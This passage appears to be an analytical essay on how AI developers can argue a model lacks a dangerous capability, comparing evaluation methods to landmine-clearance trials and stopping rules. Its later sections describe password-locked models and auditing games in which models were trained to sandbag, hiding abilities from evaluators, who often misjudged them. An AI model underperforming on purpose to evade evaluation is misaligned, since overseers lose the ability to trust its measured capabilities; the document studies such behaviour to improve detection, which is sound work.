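The easiest way to argue that a model lacks a capability is to show that it is too small, or had too little training, to have it. This works well for very weak models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and only the largest did well enough on medical questions for the tests to be informative. We can conclude without an elaborate evaluation that a model with 61 million parameters could not do a doctor's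 job.

Closer to the threshold, the argument is much weaker, because models of the same size can know very different things. Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages, so they switched to educational pages. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with the same design on the same amount of text, but removed material related to biological threats from some of the training sets. The models had similar general abilities but very different knowledge of the removed subject. An assessor who saw only size, training compute and general scores could not have told which models had that knowledge. Those measures would also fail to identify a small model that someone had trained heavily on dangerous material.

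General scores also hide uneven abilities. Suppose one model scores 60% in each of ten subjects, while another scores 95% in computer security and 55% in the other nine. The second model has a lower average, 59%, but is much better at computer security, the subject that worries the assessor. The amount of computing used in training also leaves out the computing that users later devote to tools, repeated attempts or long chains of reasoning.

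A more careful version compares the new model with one already judged safe. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to assess a model less extensively if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

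This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, and it improves on the argument from size because the benchmarks relate to the risk in question. It can still fail in several ways:

- **The first judgement was wrong.** Every model that passes by comparison then inherits the mistake.
- **The benchmark is too easy.** If both models score 98%, the test cannot show which is more capable.
- **Small increases add up.** If each model is compared with the one before it, ten increases that are each too small to matter may together be large. Comparing every model with the one that had the full assessment avoids this.
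- **The old model was safe for another reason.** Its developer may have relied on safeguards or restricted access. A new model that is no more capable could then be dangerous without them.

Deminers make similar comparisons between pieces of land. In a targeted investigation, they search the parts of an area most likely to contain mines. GICHD explains that finding none there, combined with other evidence, can raise confidence that the rest is free of mines. This works best where armies laid mines in a pattern, and less well where they are scattered unpredictably. AI models' abilities are probably closer to the scattered case, since a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at others they find hard.

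### The argument from a missing skill

A developer can also argue that a model lacks a skill the harm requires. If breaking into an electricity company takes five steps and the model cannot do the third, it cannot complete the break-in alone, and the developer need not test the other four steps. Testing for one required skill is also often easier and safer than testing for the harm itself. Google DeepMind has used this kind of argument about models that might secretly work against their developers.

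The argument is valid only if every possible route to the harm requires the missing skill. An attacker who cannot find a flaw in the company's software might buy a stolen password instead. People tend to list the steps that a human expert would take, but a model may have other options, such as trying thousands of variations of an attack, which no human would have the patience to do. The inference is safer when the missing skill is more basic, such as keeping track of a task for more than a few minutes, because a model without that skill will struggle with almost any complicated attack. A model that doesn't know one particular technique may use another.

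The missing skill can also come from outside the model. If the user can do step three, the model only has to do the other four. The bounded claim about people without security training rules out such help from the user, but it allows web search and a command line, so the model might find a program that does the step. The developer therefore has to show that the model, its user and its tools together lack the skill, which is harder than showing that the model alone lacks it.

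### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from ever acquiring a dangerous skill by removing dangerous material from its training data, rather than look for evidence that the skill is missing. As evidence, this resembles a former commander's testimony that no unit ever laid mines in a certain valley. If such testimony is true and complete, it is better evidence than any number of searches that found no mines.

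It may also last longer than ordinary safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that such training often suppresses abilities without removing them. Someone with a copy of the model may then be able to restore them with a little more training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering does better. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A less strict version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The questions covered biology related to biological threats but were chosen to be harmless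 in themselves.

Always picking the longest answer on the original test would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and added a version that never shows the model the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not suffer.

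O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models, which remained substantially resistant after as many as 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Protections added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. But O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a very large amount of retraining. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset and test questions they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make.

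Rathi and Radford continued the retraining until it succeeded. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and filtered the training data by removing either individual medical words and phrases or whole documents. Before retraining, their largest model filtered by words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

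With enough retraining, though, the filtered models matched the unfiltered one at predicting medical text. The best-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to do so as a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. Filtering can therefore greatly increase the training needed to restore a capability, but it does not make restoring it impossible. A claim that a model lacks a capability because of filtering should state how much further training it allows for, especially if anyone can download the model.

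| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biology related to biological threats | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Before retraining | Chance level on the stricter test | Near chance on two sets of exam questions |
| Retraining | Stopped at about 300 million tokens | Continued until the model caught up |
| Result | Substantial resistance | Ability to predict medical text restored |

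Results from another kind of model are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left a group of viruses out of its training data for safety. Retraining recovered some of the excluded knowledge quickly, but other parts were much harder to recover. The model also showed signs of having some of the relevant information before any retraining, presumably because it could infer it from related material that the developers had kept.

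Filters also miss some material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English training documents that contained occasional French phrases. A filter that catches every textbook on a subject may still miss thousands of passing remarks about it. The record of what a developer removed is therefore only indirect evidence of what the model does not know, so someone still has to test the model.

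The most serious weakness of filtering is that users can supply the information it removed. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A different defence, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

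A model adds little by repeating a single fact from an abstract to someone who already has the paper. It may add more if it can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to a beginner. Evidence from filtering therefore supports a claim about a model without web search much better than a claim about a model with it.

Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking is probably a difficult case too, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming, which few developers would remove from a model they hope to sell to programmers.

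### Asking the staff

Developers can also ask the people who use a model every day what it can do. Anthropic has asked its own staff whether a new model could replace a junior researcher, and has used the answers as evidence about how far the model could automate AI research. The staff have seen the model attempt hundreds of real tasks, including long, messy ones that no benchmark covers.

Staff members' answers are useful only for work they understand. A machine learning engineer can judge whether a model does a machine learning engineer's job, but probably not whether it could help someone make a weapon. The question also has to match the danger. A model can replace a colleague only if it can do everything the colleague does, so staff who are asked whether it could may honestly answer no for years because it is bad at one part of the job. That same model might do the other nine tenths,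 which could speed up research a great deal and change how the whole laboratory works.

The answers are also not independent, because colleagues talk to one another, use the model with the same tools and work for a company that wants to release it. If 20 of them say no, that is much weaker evidence than 20 independent answers would be. Surveyors would also want to know how the developer chose the 20, what each had tried to get the model to do, and whether anyone had spent weeks trying to get its best performance.

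When people are asked whether they have seen a model show a dangerous capability, a single yes deserves more attention than its share of the answers. If one villager reports seeing a mine and nineteen have seen nothing, a surveyor asks that villager to point out the place rather than averaging the reports. A developer can likewise ask the person who said yes to show what the model did, and then have someone else try to repeat it.

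## Trials with planted targets

To find out how often a searcher misses things, someone has to hide targets, record where they are, and send in a searcher who doesn't know the locations. Deminers call this a blind trial. AI researchers have recently begun to run a version in which one team gives a model an ability and hides it, and another team tries to get the model to show it.

Deminers need trials with planted targets because laboratory tests can measure how a detector responds to metal, but not how well a tired person uses it. Mueller, Gaal and colleagues (2004), in *ITEP Test Trials for Detection Reliability Assessment of Metal Detectors*, conclude that the effect of the operator has to be studied statistically, which takes several people and a large number of buried mines.

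### Metal detectors in Germany and Croatia

*Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance* (Gaal, 2007) describes four blind trials of European metal detectors held between 2003 and 2005, two at Oberjettenberg in Germany and two at Benkovac in Croatia. The organisers cleared metal from lanes a metre wide, then buried targets in them, mostly real mines that they had made safe. Operators searched the lanes and marked every spot where the detector signalled. A mark close enough to a target counted as a find, and any other mark counted as a false alarm. The operators changed detectors and lanes on a fixed plan, so that a weak operator would not make a good detector look bad.

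At Benkovac in July 2003, eight operators tested four detector models in three soils, two of them magnetic enough to interfere with the detectors. Each 30-metre lane held 32 targets at depths down to 20 centimetres. The PMA-2, a small anti-personnel mine with little metal, was one of the hardest to find. In a magnetic soil from Obrovac, three of the detectors found only about half of the PMA-2s at 7 centimetres, and fewer below that. The fourth found less than half at any depth and gave many more false alarms, although it did about as well as the others in ordinary clay. A detector's probability of finding a mine therefore depends on the soil, the type of mine, its depth and the operator.

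Results depended heavily on the operators. At Benkovac, the three who were working deminers at the time did better than the other five, who had moved on to quality assurance or more senior jobs. At Oberjettenberg, where the operators were soldiers with no demining experience, the organisers ran a second trial in November 2003 with longer training and fewer runs a day. These changes raised the share of targets found from 84% to 90% under conditions common to both trials, cutting misses by more than a third.

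In the last trial, at Benkovac in 2005, four working deminers wore their protective equipment and did no more than two runs a day, and a supervisor rechecked part of each lane. There were no significant differences between the deminers. The detectors still had trouble with depth. In a separate test, the deminers knew where the PMA-2s were and only had to say whether the detector registered them. In the Obrovac soil, the average maximum detection depth ranged from 7.4 to 10 centimetres, depending on the detector model. None of those detectors would have been adequate for a contract to clear that soil to 13 centimetres, the minimum for anti-personnel mines in Cambodia.

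After the second Oberjettenberg trial, operators dug up the source of every signal. In all but one of the lanes, almost every false alarm came from a metal fragment that the organisers had missed while preparing the ground. The organisers had also searched those lanes with metal detectors, and Gaal concludes that this method can never produce a lane completely free of metal.

Scoring rules can also count a detected target as missed. In a 2004 trial in Mozambique, deminers were scored as missing two of eight deeply buried mines of one type. The mine gives two separate signals, and both marks fell just outside the permitted distance. When the same deminers dug, they found both mines.

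### Dogs near Kabul

*Detection of Landmines by Dogs* (McLean, Sargisson and Mansfield, 2005) reports a trial that GICHD ran at an abandoned golf course near Kabul. The organisers buried 114 mines of eight types, at depths from the surface to 25 centimetres, in strips 40 metres long and 8 metres wide. They washed the mines several times and handled them with gloves, so that dogs would not find them by human scent, and then left them in the ground for months. In five rounds between October 2002 and September 2003, 39 working mine dogs searched the strips. The dogs had 539 chances to find a mine, with each mine counted again in every round.

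The dogs found large mines more often than small ones, and shallow mines more often than deep ones. They did best in October 2002, after years of drought, and worst in April and June 2003, just after heavy rain. The rain seems to have washed the scent downhill. Some dogs clearly smelled a mine but searched back and forth below it, and one marked a spot 2.3 metres away. At the time, deminers dug only within a metre of a dog's mark, so on real land they would have missed such mines. The Afghan dog centre responded by enlarging the search area from 4 square metres to 16 wherever deminers found nothing in the smaller area.

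As at Oberjettenberg, many false alarms had a real cause. The site was an old battlefield, and the soil at many of the falsely marked spots contained as much explosive residue as the soil above the mines. These spots also had more residue than the soil above the mines that the dogs missed.

McLean and colleagues insist that nobody should use their results to argue about how reliable mine dogs are. They wanted to learn why dogs miss mines, so they needed the dogs to miss some. More than half of the mines lay deeper than 13 centimetres, the dogs worked longer than usual, and only one dog searched each strip, although Afghan practice required two.

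### Passing an accreditation test

Accreditation tests are used to answer a simpler question, whether a particular animal is good enough to work. APOPO, an organisation that trains dogs and rats to find mines, had twelve dogs accredited in Cambodia in April 2025. Each dog and its handler searched four boxes of 10 by 10 metres that might contain hidden explosives. The dog had to indicate within 1.25 metres of a target. A second false indication in any box meant failure, so a dog could not pass by indicating everywhere.

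Rats trained to detect land mines must score 100% on a two-day blind test, according to Scientific American's *Giant African Rats Detect Land Mines and TB for a Living*. The trainers don't know where the mines are, so they cannot give the answer away by tensing up as the rat approaches one.

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a rat finds nearly all mines. In a test with six mines, a rat that finds 90% of mines will find all six 53% of the time, and a rat that finds only 70% will do so 12% of the time. If rats that fail may retake the test up to twice, the 70% rat's chance of passing rises to 31%. Finding all six shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rat finds more than about 61% of mines. To show with the same confidence that it finds more than 95%, the rat would have to find 59 out of 59.

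A short test can still help screen out bad animals, particularly if inspectors keep testing the ones that pass. But a certificate alone does not provide a detection probability, so someone who needs one for a calculation should ask how many targets the test contained.

### Why trial results may not carry over to the field

The Oberjettenberg and Benkovac trials probably made the operators look worse than they are. Gaal gives several reasons. The organisers chose difficult depths, because a trial in which every detector finds nearly everything cannot show which is best. The operators had little time to get used to each detector model, and in the early trials they had to hurry. Above all, they knew that no mine would explode, so they were less careful. Gaal argues that deminers would have far more accidents if they really missed so many mines.

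That argument has some merit, because deminers walk over ground they have just searched. But a mine at 15 centimetres may not explode under a boot, so a low number of accidents is better evidence about shallow mines than about deep ones.

Trials can also be too easy. The organisers choose which mines to bury from the types they know about. Operators expect to find something, and they search a tidy lane instead of a hillside covered in thorn bushes.

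Practitioners often reject disappointing results. McLean and colleagues report that the usual response to talks about such trials is "our experience is that the technology is better than that". Experience is a poor guide because deminers see every mine they find but learn of a missed one only if it later hurts someone or another team finds it. Several trials of that period found that detection fell off at depths much shallower than the recommended 13 centimetres, a figure that reflected what people believed detectors could do.

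Gaal rejects testing deminers without telling them, by hiding harmless mines in what they think is a real minefield. Most real mines lie near the surface, where deminers find nearly all of them, so the trial would need a very large area to measure the few misses. Deminers often know the district and would notice something odd. Worst of all, once they learned of the trial, they could never again be sure that a minefield was real, and might become careless in a real one.

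Gaal believes that no trial can reveal how many mines deminers leave behind, and would rather investigate accidents, though even that would give only rough estimates. This seems too pessimistic about what trials can rule out, because a bad result caused by the equipment is much more likely to hold in the field than a good one. If a detector misses half of the PMA-2 mines at 7 centimetres even when the operator is standing over them, the operator's fear in a real minefield will not help it find many more.

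### Language models with a locked ability

In AI, a planted target is an ability that researchers know a model has but that does not show up in ordinary use. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is there, so if a tester without the password fails to find it, the tester has missed something.

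The locked models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the weak models they imitated had between 1 and 7 billion. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code, answering multiple-choice questions, and a toy exercise. Without using the password, the researchers then tried to recover the full ability by further training:

- **With good demonstrations**, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.
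- **With poor demonstrations**, such as answers from a weaker model, the locked model improved beyond its teacher but did not reach its full ability, however many examples it saw.
- **With no good demonstrations but a way to grade answers**, rewarding the model for better answers still often worked, provided that its first attempts were not too bad.

Recovery also spread. Training on one kind of problem could unlock others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

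These results were encouraging for dangerous-capability testing, but they depended on good training examples. If a model can do something that no available expert can, nobody can write those examples. For some dangerous tasks, writing them would itself be hazardous.

The testers also needed to be able to train the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with access to a model's weights can already bring out hidden abilities by training on examples. An outside tester who can only send prompts cannot do that, and so is much less likely to detect hidden abilities in the same model.

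### The auditing game

In the 2024 study, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging models without that knowledge. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and partners from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into a red team, which prepared the models, and a blue team, which had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

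In a practice round with simple models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. For the main game, the red team tried harder and prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, both made from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer.

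The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts, and apply "probes", which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models on up to 16 examples per test.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
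| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | Harmless (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | Sandbagging (right) | Harmless (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | Sandbagging (wrong) | Harmless (right) |
| Yew | Harmless | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two and a half right on average. At the end of the first phase, the team reported that Cedar was the only one of the five that should be released.

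The most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The team expected Yew to do better than the small model, and when it didn't, they gave a 95% chance that it was sandbagging. They may have overstated their confidence, because the rules rewarded confident answers. Arguing that a model must be safe because it is small is the reverse error, and both come from wrongly predicting a model's capability from its size.

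Different prompts didn't help much, because they improved the harmless models about as much as the sandbaggers. The probes pointed to Cedar more clearly than anything else in the first phase. But they also reacted to some of the odd habits, and the team didn't rely on them.

Training on one correct example of the test in question worked much better. On every test where Cedar had been sandbagging, its scores rose at least to the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time before it could try this with Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, when they knew the answer, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. In a real inspection, this would still count as a miss because the team didn't use the method in time.

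Training on a different test revealed Cedar but not Oak. Training the models to stop refusing requests revealed neither. That method had worked in earlier experiments, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which used training material closer to the test. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot hack therefore has to train it on hacking, because training on general knowledge may not bring out the ability.

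Training also caused false alarms. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, though Baobab was not holding back. The size of a rise also doesn't show how much a model was holding back. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35.

For an absence claim, these false alarms matter less than they did in the game. The blue team had to say whether each model was sandbagging, so it had to explain every improvement. A developer making an inability argument only has to show that the model stays below the danger threshold after testers have tried to raise its score. If Baobab stays below the threshold, the developer doesn't need to know why it improved. If training raises a model's score above the threshold, the developer can no longer make the claim, even if the model learned something new and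 had hidden nothing. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate for now on using training to remove possible sandbagging, because detecting it is harder.

### Other ways of finding a hidden ability

Psychologists have long tested for people who fake memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing and has to choose between two answers will be right about half the time. On 100 such questions, the chance of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is about 1 in 570, so a person who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in a particular position and did not avoid the right ones. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability, but a score at chance does not rule one out.

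*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes another method, which compares what happens inside a model when it is sandbagging and when it is not. To get the second condition, the researchers write the start of the model's answer, which partly restores the hidden ability. They don't supply the password, because a tester who had it wouldn't need the method. Like keeping trainers ignorant of where the mines are, this precaution tests whether the method works without the answer.

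### Planted and natural abilities

All of this evidence comes from abilities that someone hid on purpose. An assessor also cares about abilities that arose in ordinary training without anyone knowing, and it is not obvious which kind is easier to find.

Planted abilities are probably easier to recover than natural ones. Researchers hide an ability with a fairly short period of extra training, and a little more training in the opposite direction may be enough to undo this. The model can also already do the whole task, so the tester only has to get it to do so. A natural ability might need the right tools, a long series of steps, or several skills that the model has never combined. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that training on examples does not show how much a model would gain from tools. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent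 Knowledge*, add that if a few rounds of prompting are enough to recover a planted ability, that success is weak evidence that the same methods would work on more capable models.

On the other hand, the red team in the auditing game chose both the models and the tests in order to win, whereas nobody would have picked the tests to hide underperformance that arose by accident in training. The red team also trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the blue team had no written plan to find. A model that decided on its own to underperform might have to reason about it first, and testers could notice that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues accept that real sandbaggers could be either easier or harder to find than theirs.

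Whether success with locked models carries over to other models depends on why the ability failed to show. If the model was only given the wrong prompts, one good example may well bring the ability out, much as it did for the locked models. If the ability depends on better tools or a longer attempt, a developer with a perfect record on locked models could still miss it every time.

Deminers can measure how a copy of a mine differs from a real one. Before the 2005 trial at Benkovac, the organisers did not have enough real PMA-2 mines, so they used copies in one of the soils. They then held copies and real mines in front of the same detectors and found that the copies were slightly harder to detect, by an average of 9 millimetres. AI researchers have almost nothing to compare their planted abilities with. Greenblatt and colleagues planted abilities because they knew of only a few natural cases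 in which testers had failed to bring out an ability that a model had.

Researchers could run more trials on older models. Whenever users discover an ability that the developer's tests missed, researchers could give the original version of the model to testers who have not heard of the discovery and count how many find it. The sample would be biased towards abilities that somebody eventually found, but nobody would have planted them.

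### Putting a recovery rate into a claim

A recovery rate cannot simply replace the detection probability, because it applies only to models whose ability is hidden. To combine the two, an assessor needs three numbers:

- p, the chance before testing that the model has the capability
- h, the chance that ordinary tests would not show it if the model had it
- r, the chance that the extra effort would then recover it.

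If ordinary tests always reveal an ability that is not hidden, the detection probability is 1 − h(1 − r).

Suppose 20% of models have the dangerous capability (p) and it is hidden in 30% of those (h). Of 1,000 models, 200 have the capability, and it is hidden in 60. If testers do not try to recover hidden capabilities, 860 models look harmless, but 60 of them (7%) have the capability. If testers recover 90% of the hidden capabilities, 806 models look harmless, and 6 of them (0.7%) have the capability.

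The value of r has to come from trials, and so far the trials have been very small. In the main auditing game, training on one example recovered the ability of both sandbaggers, if we count the attempt on Oak made after the game. From two successes in two trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the method works more than 22% of the time. Even that assumes the two cases were independent, though both sandbaggers came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

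The table uses lower bounds of this kind as the recovery rate. Its last column also assumes a 30% chance that the method does not work at all on natural abilities, since they differ from planted ones.

| Planted abilities recovered | Lower bound on r | Chance the model has the capability | The same, with a 30% chance that the method fails on natural abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
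| 2 of 2 | 22% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Perfect method | 100% | 0% | 2.2% |

Increasing the number of planted models from two to ten changes both columns substantially. Beyond ten, the last column barely changes, and it can't fall below 2.2% however many models are planted. A method that finds planted abilities may still miss natural ones, as a metal detector can miss mines that contain little metal. Once a developer has recovered a few dozen planted abilities, recovering a handful of natural ones would be more informative than recovering another hundred planted ones.

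The recovery rate also applies only to the conditions of the trial. If testers had the weights, good examples and a week for each model, their rate does not apply to an inspector who has two days and can only send prompts. A developer who cites a recovery rate should say how many planted models the testers faced, how many different original models those came from, what access and time the testers had, and how often they wrongly flagged a harmless model.

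The weakest number in the calculation is h. The 30% is invented, and trials with planted targets cannot measure the real value, because the researchers decide how many of the models have something to hide. With no recovery effort, the chance of a missed capability would be 1.2% if h were 5% and 17% if h were 80%. At 80%, the claim would depend almost entirely on r.

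## The search itself and the decision to stop

AI developers testing for a dangerous capability could always give the model another hundred attempts, just as deminers could always search a field once more, so both need a rule for when to stop. Deminers use a standard called "all reasonable effort", which national authorities turn into written criteria. AI developers have guidance on how to search for a capability, but much less on when they have searched enough.

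### All reasonable effort

UNMAS defines "all reasonable effort" as the minimum acceptable level of effort to identify contaminated areas or to remove the presence or suspicion of explosives. A team has reached that level when more resources would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". The team must therefore do at least this much, but it may leave a field when it would probably find nothing in another week there and would find dozens of mines in a week elsewhere.

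The definition alone doesn't specify how much of a field to search. One supervisor might think a quarter is reasonable, and another might insist on all of it. UNMAS therefore asks each national authority to set criteria in its own standards, after consulting operators, local authorities and communities. The criteria have to be national because the evidence differs from place to place. For example, some armies laid mines in straight rows, while some guerrillas scattered them along footpaths.

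The authority should also set the criteria for stopping before the work starts. Otherwise, an operator who is behind schedule is likely to find reasons to stop, while fear of blame may lead an official to prolong the search. With written criteria, two teams with the same evidence should reach the same decision, and an inspector can check whether they did.

UNMAS gives examples of criteria for releasing land after a technical survey. An authority might accept any of these:

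- a tilling machine over the whole area, followed by a second method over the whole area
- systematic manual clearance of at least 25% of the area
- one mine detection dog over the whole area.

These criteria can give very different levels of confidence. Suppose a field has an even chance of containing a single mine, which could be anywhere. If the mine is there, a perfect search of a quarter of the field has only a 25% chance of finding it, so finding nothing lowers the chance that the field is mined from 50% to 43%. If the field instead has ten mines scattered independently, the same search has a 94% chance of finding at least one. The 25% rule is therefore reasonable where people laid many mines but poor where they laid one or two. The dog rule depends on how well the dog works in local conditions. In one of UNMAS's fictional countries, the authority uses a second method whenever the first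 dog finds nothing.

### Depth, edges and records

A search also needs a limit on depth. In another of the fictional countries, deminers investigated every signal down to 25 centimetres, to be sure of finding all metal in the top 20. Their records then showed that 99% of the mines lay within 10 centimetres of the surface. The authority reduced the investigation depth to 15 centimetres, which spared deminers much digging in hard ground. It measured this depth from the original ground level, so they still dug deeper where sediment had built up.

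A third country ignored similar evidence. Its machines excavated to 30 centimetres, although no mine had turned up below 20. Managers kept to that depth because they feared blame for an accident with a deeper mine. Land release slowed, and the country later had to ask for more time to meet its obligations under the mine ban treaty. UNMAS presents the extra digging as a failure to apply all reasonable effort, which means a programme can breach that standard by doing too much.

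Detectors miss more deep mines than shallow ones, so the true share below 10 centimetres was probably higher than the 1% in the depth records. An authority could check by excavating a few plots to the old depth before changing the rule.

The right depth also depends on what people will do with the land. For cluster munitions, the standard depth is 20 centimetres in Cambodia, 25 in Laos and 30 in Vietnam, according to White, in *The Challenge of Long-term Risk Management in Mine Action*. Each national authority set its figure by deciding how much risk is acceptable under current use. In Cam Lo District in Vietnam, clearance to 30 centimetres makes the land safe for present farming. If someone later wants to dig foundations there, the authority has to reconsider whether that depth is enough.

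Deminers who reach the edge of a minefield keep clearing for a set distance, called the fade-out, beyond the last find. Keeley proposes calculating this distance from the spread of earlier finds. In the cluster-munition clearance that UNMAS describes, survey teams divide the land into boxes 50 metres square and spend about half an hour on each, checking only whether it contains any bomblets. Clearance teams then start in the contaminated boxes and clear the full fade-out distance around any bomblet near the edge. If they find another bomblet within that distance, they extend the search, so they stop only after clearing the full distance without a new find. The programme records the position of every bomblet and uses these records to set the fade-out distance.

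All of this has to leave an audit trail, which for UNMAS includes the national criteria, the operator's procedures, training and accreditation records, equipment tests, logs of key decisions, completion reports and the results of inspections. In one of UNMAS's fictional countries, teams began urgent work in towns without such a trail. They kept spreadsheets on their own laptops, used the same words to mean different things, and lost some of the data. Later, nobody could tell whether certain areas had been cleared, and the authority had to send teams back to land that might already have been safe.

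### As low as reasonably practicable

A similar principle in industrial safety is that operators should reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". *Residual Risk Management* (2020), a technical note compiled by GICHD, applies this principle to explosives that remain after clearance. Some risks are so low that nobody needs to act, and some are unacceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable, or if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

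Both principles account for diminishing returns on further work. But under the industrial principle, risk above a certain level is unacceptable no matter how much work has been done or how well. The definition of all reasonable effort has no such limit, so a team with poor detectors could meet the definition and still leave a field too dangerous to plough.

The boundary of the upper band depends on how people score risks. White describes a scheme that multiplies likelihood by impact, then adds the impact again to give more weight to severe events. A score of 15 or more is unacceptable. If both scales run from one to five, an event with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact scores 10, which is in the middle band. For large bombs dropped from aircraft, White suggests adding the impact twice. The same event then scores 15 and becomes unacceptable solely because the authority gives more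 weight to impact.

AI developers should have an upper band too. If a developer has tested a model for a year and still can't rule out that it would help someone kill thousands of people, it shouldn't release the model just because a second year of tests would be unreasonable.

### Effort and safety

The main objection to the "all reasonable effort" standard is that it measures what deminers did, while a family that wants to plough the field needs to know whether there are mines in it. Two teams can work the same hours with the same care and leave different numbers of mines behind. GICHD acknowledged in a 2020 note that what counts as all reasonable effort in survey was "currently unclear", and UNMAS published its detailed guidance the following year.

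Defenders reply that the effort has to rest on evidence that it works. In one of the UNMAS cases, a mine turned up on land that deminers had cleared. Investigators found that the programme's detectors did not reliably detect that type, the Type 72, because it contains so little metal. Newer detectors did. The authority sent teams back to re-clear the places where Type 72s had previously been found. The original teams had followed their procedures, but their effort no longer counted as enough once the evidence changed.

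The standard also covers what happens after the main programme ends. A country must keep a lasting capacity, often in the police, army or emergency services, to deal with explosives that turn up later. The unit responsible needs access to the old survey and clearance records. UNMAS treats failure to plan for this as a failure to make all reasonable effort.

This answers part of the objection. In the Type 72 case, the programme corrected itself, but only after a mine turned up in supposedly safe ground. Blind trials in local soil might have revealed the problem earlier, which is a good reason to include a measured detection probability in the criteria. The lasting capacity limits the harm from mistakes but does not make them less common. It works for mines because each one can hurt only people nearby, and most can be left in the ground until a team arrives. An AI developer can keep a similar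 capacity by having people who watch for misuse and have the authority to withdraw the model, but only if it has not published the weights.

### Searching a model for a capability

An AI developer searching as deminers do would also write down the limits first. The example here is the earlier claim that version 2.1 of a model will not enable an untrained person with $10,000 to break into an electricity company. Much of the procedure below comes from guidelines by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2024) offered them as an example and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

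The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who attacks what and by which means, which determines the rest of the search. For example, an untrained attacker with $10,000 will need the model to choose the targets and interpret error messages, so the tests should not supply expert hints. A test that stops after $50 of computing would leave most of what this attacker could try unexamined.

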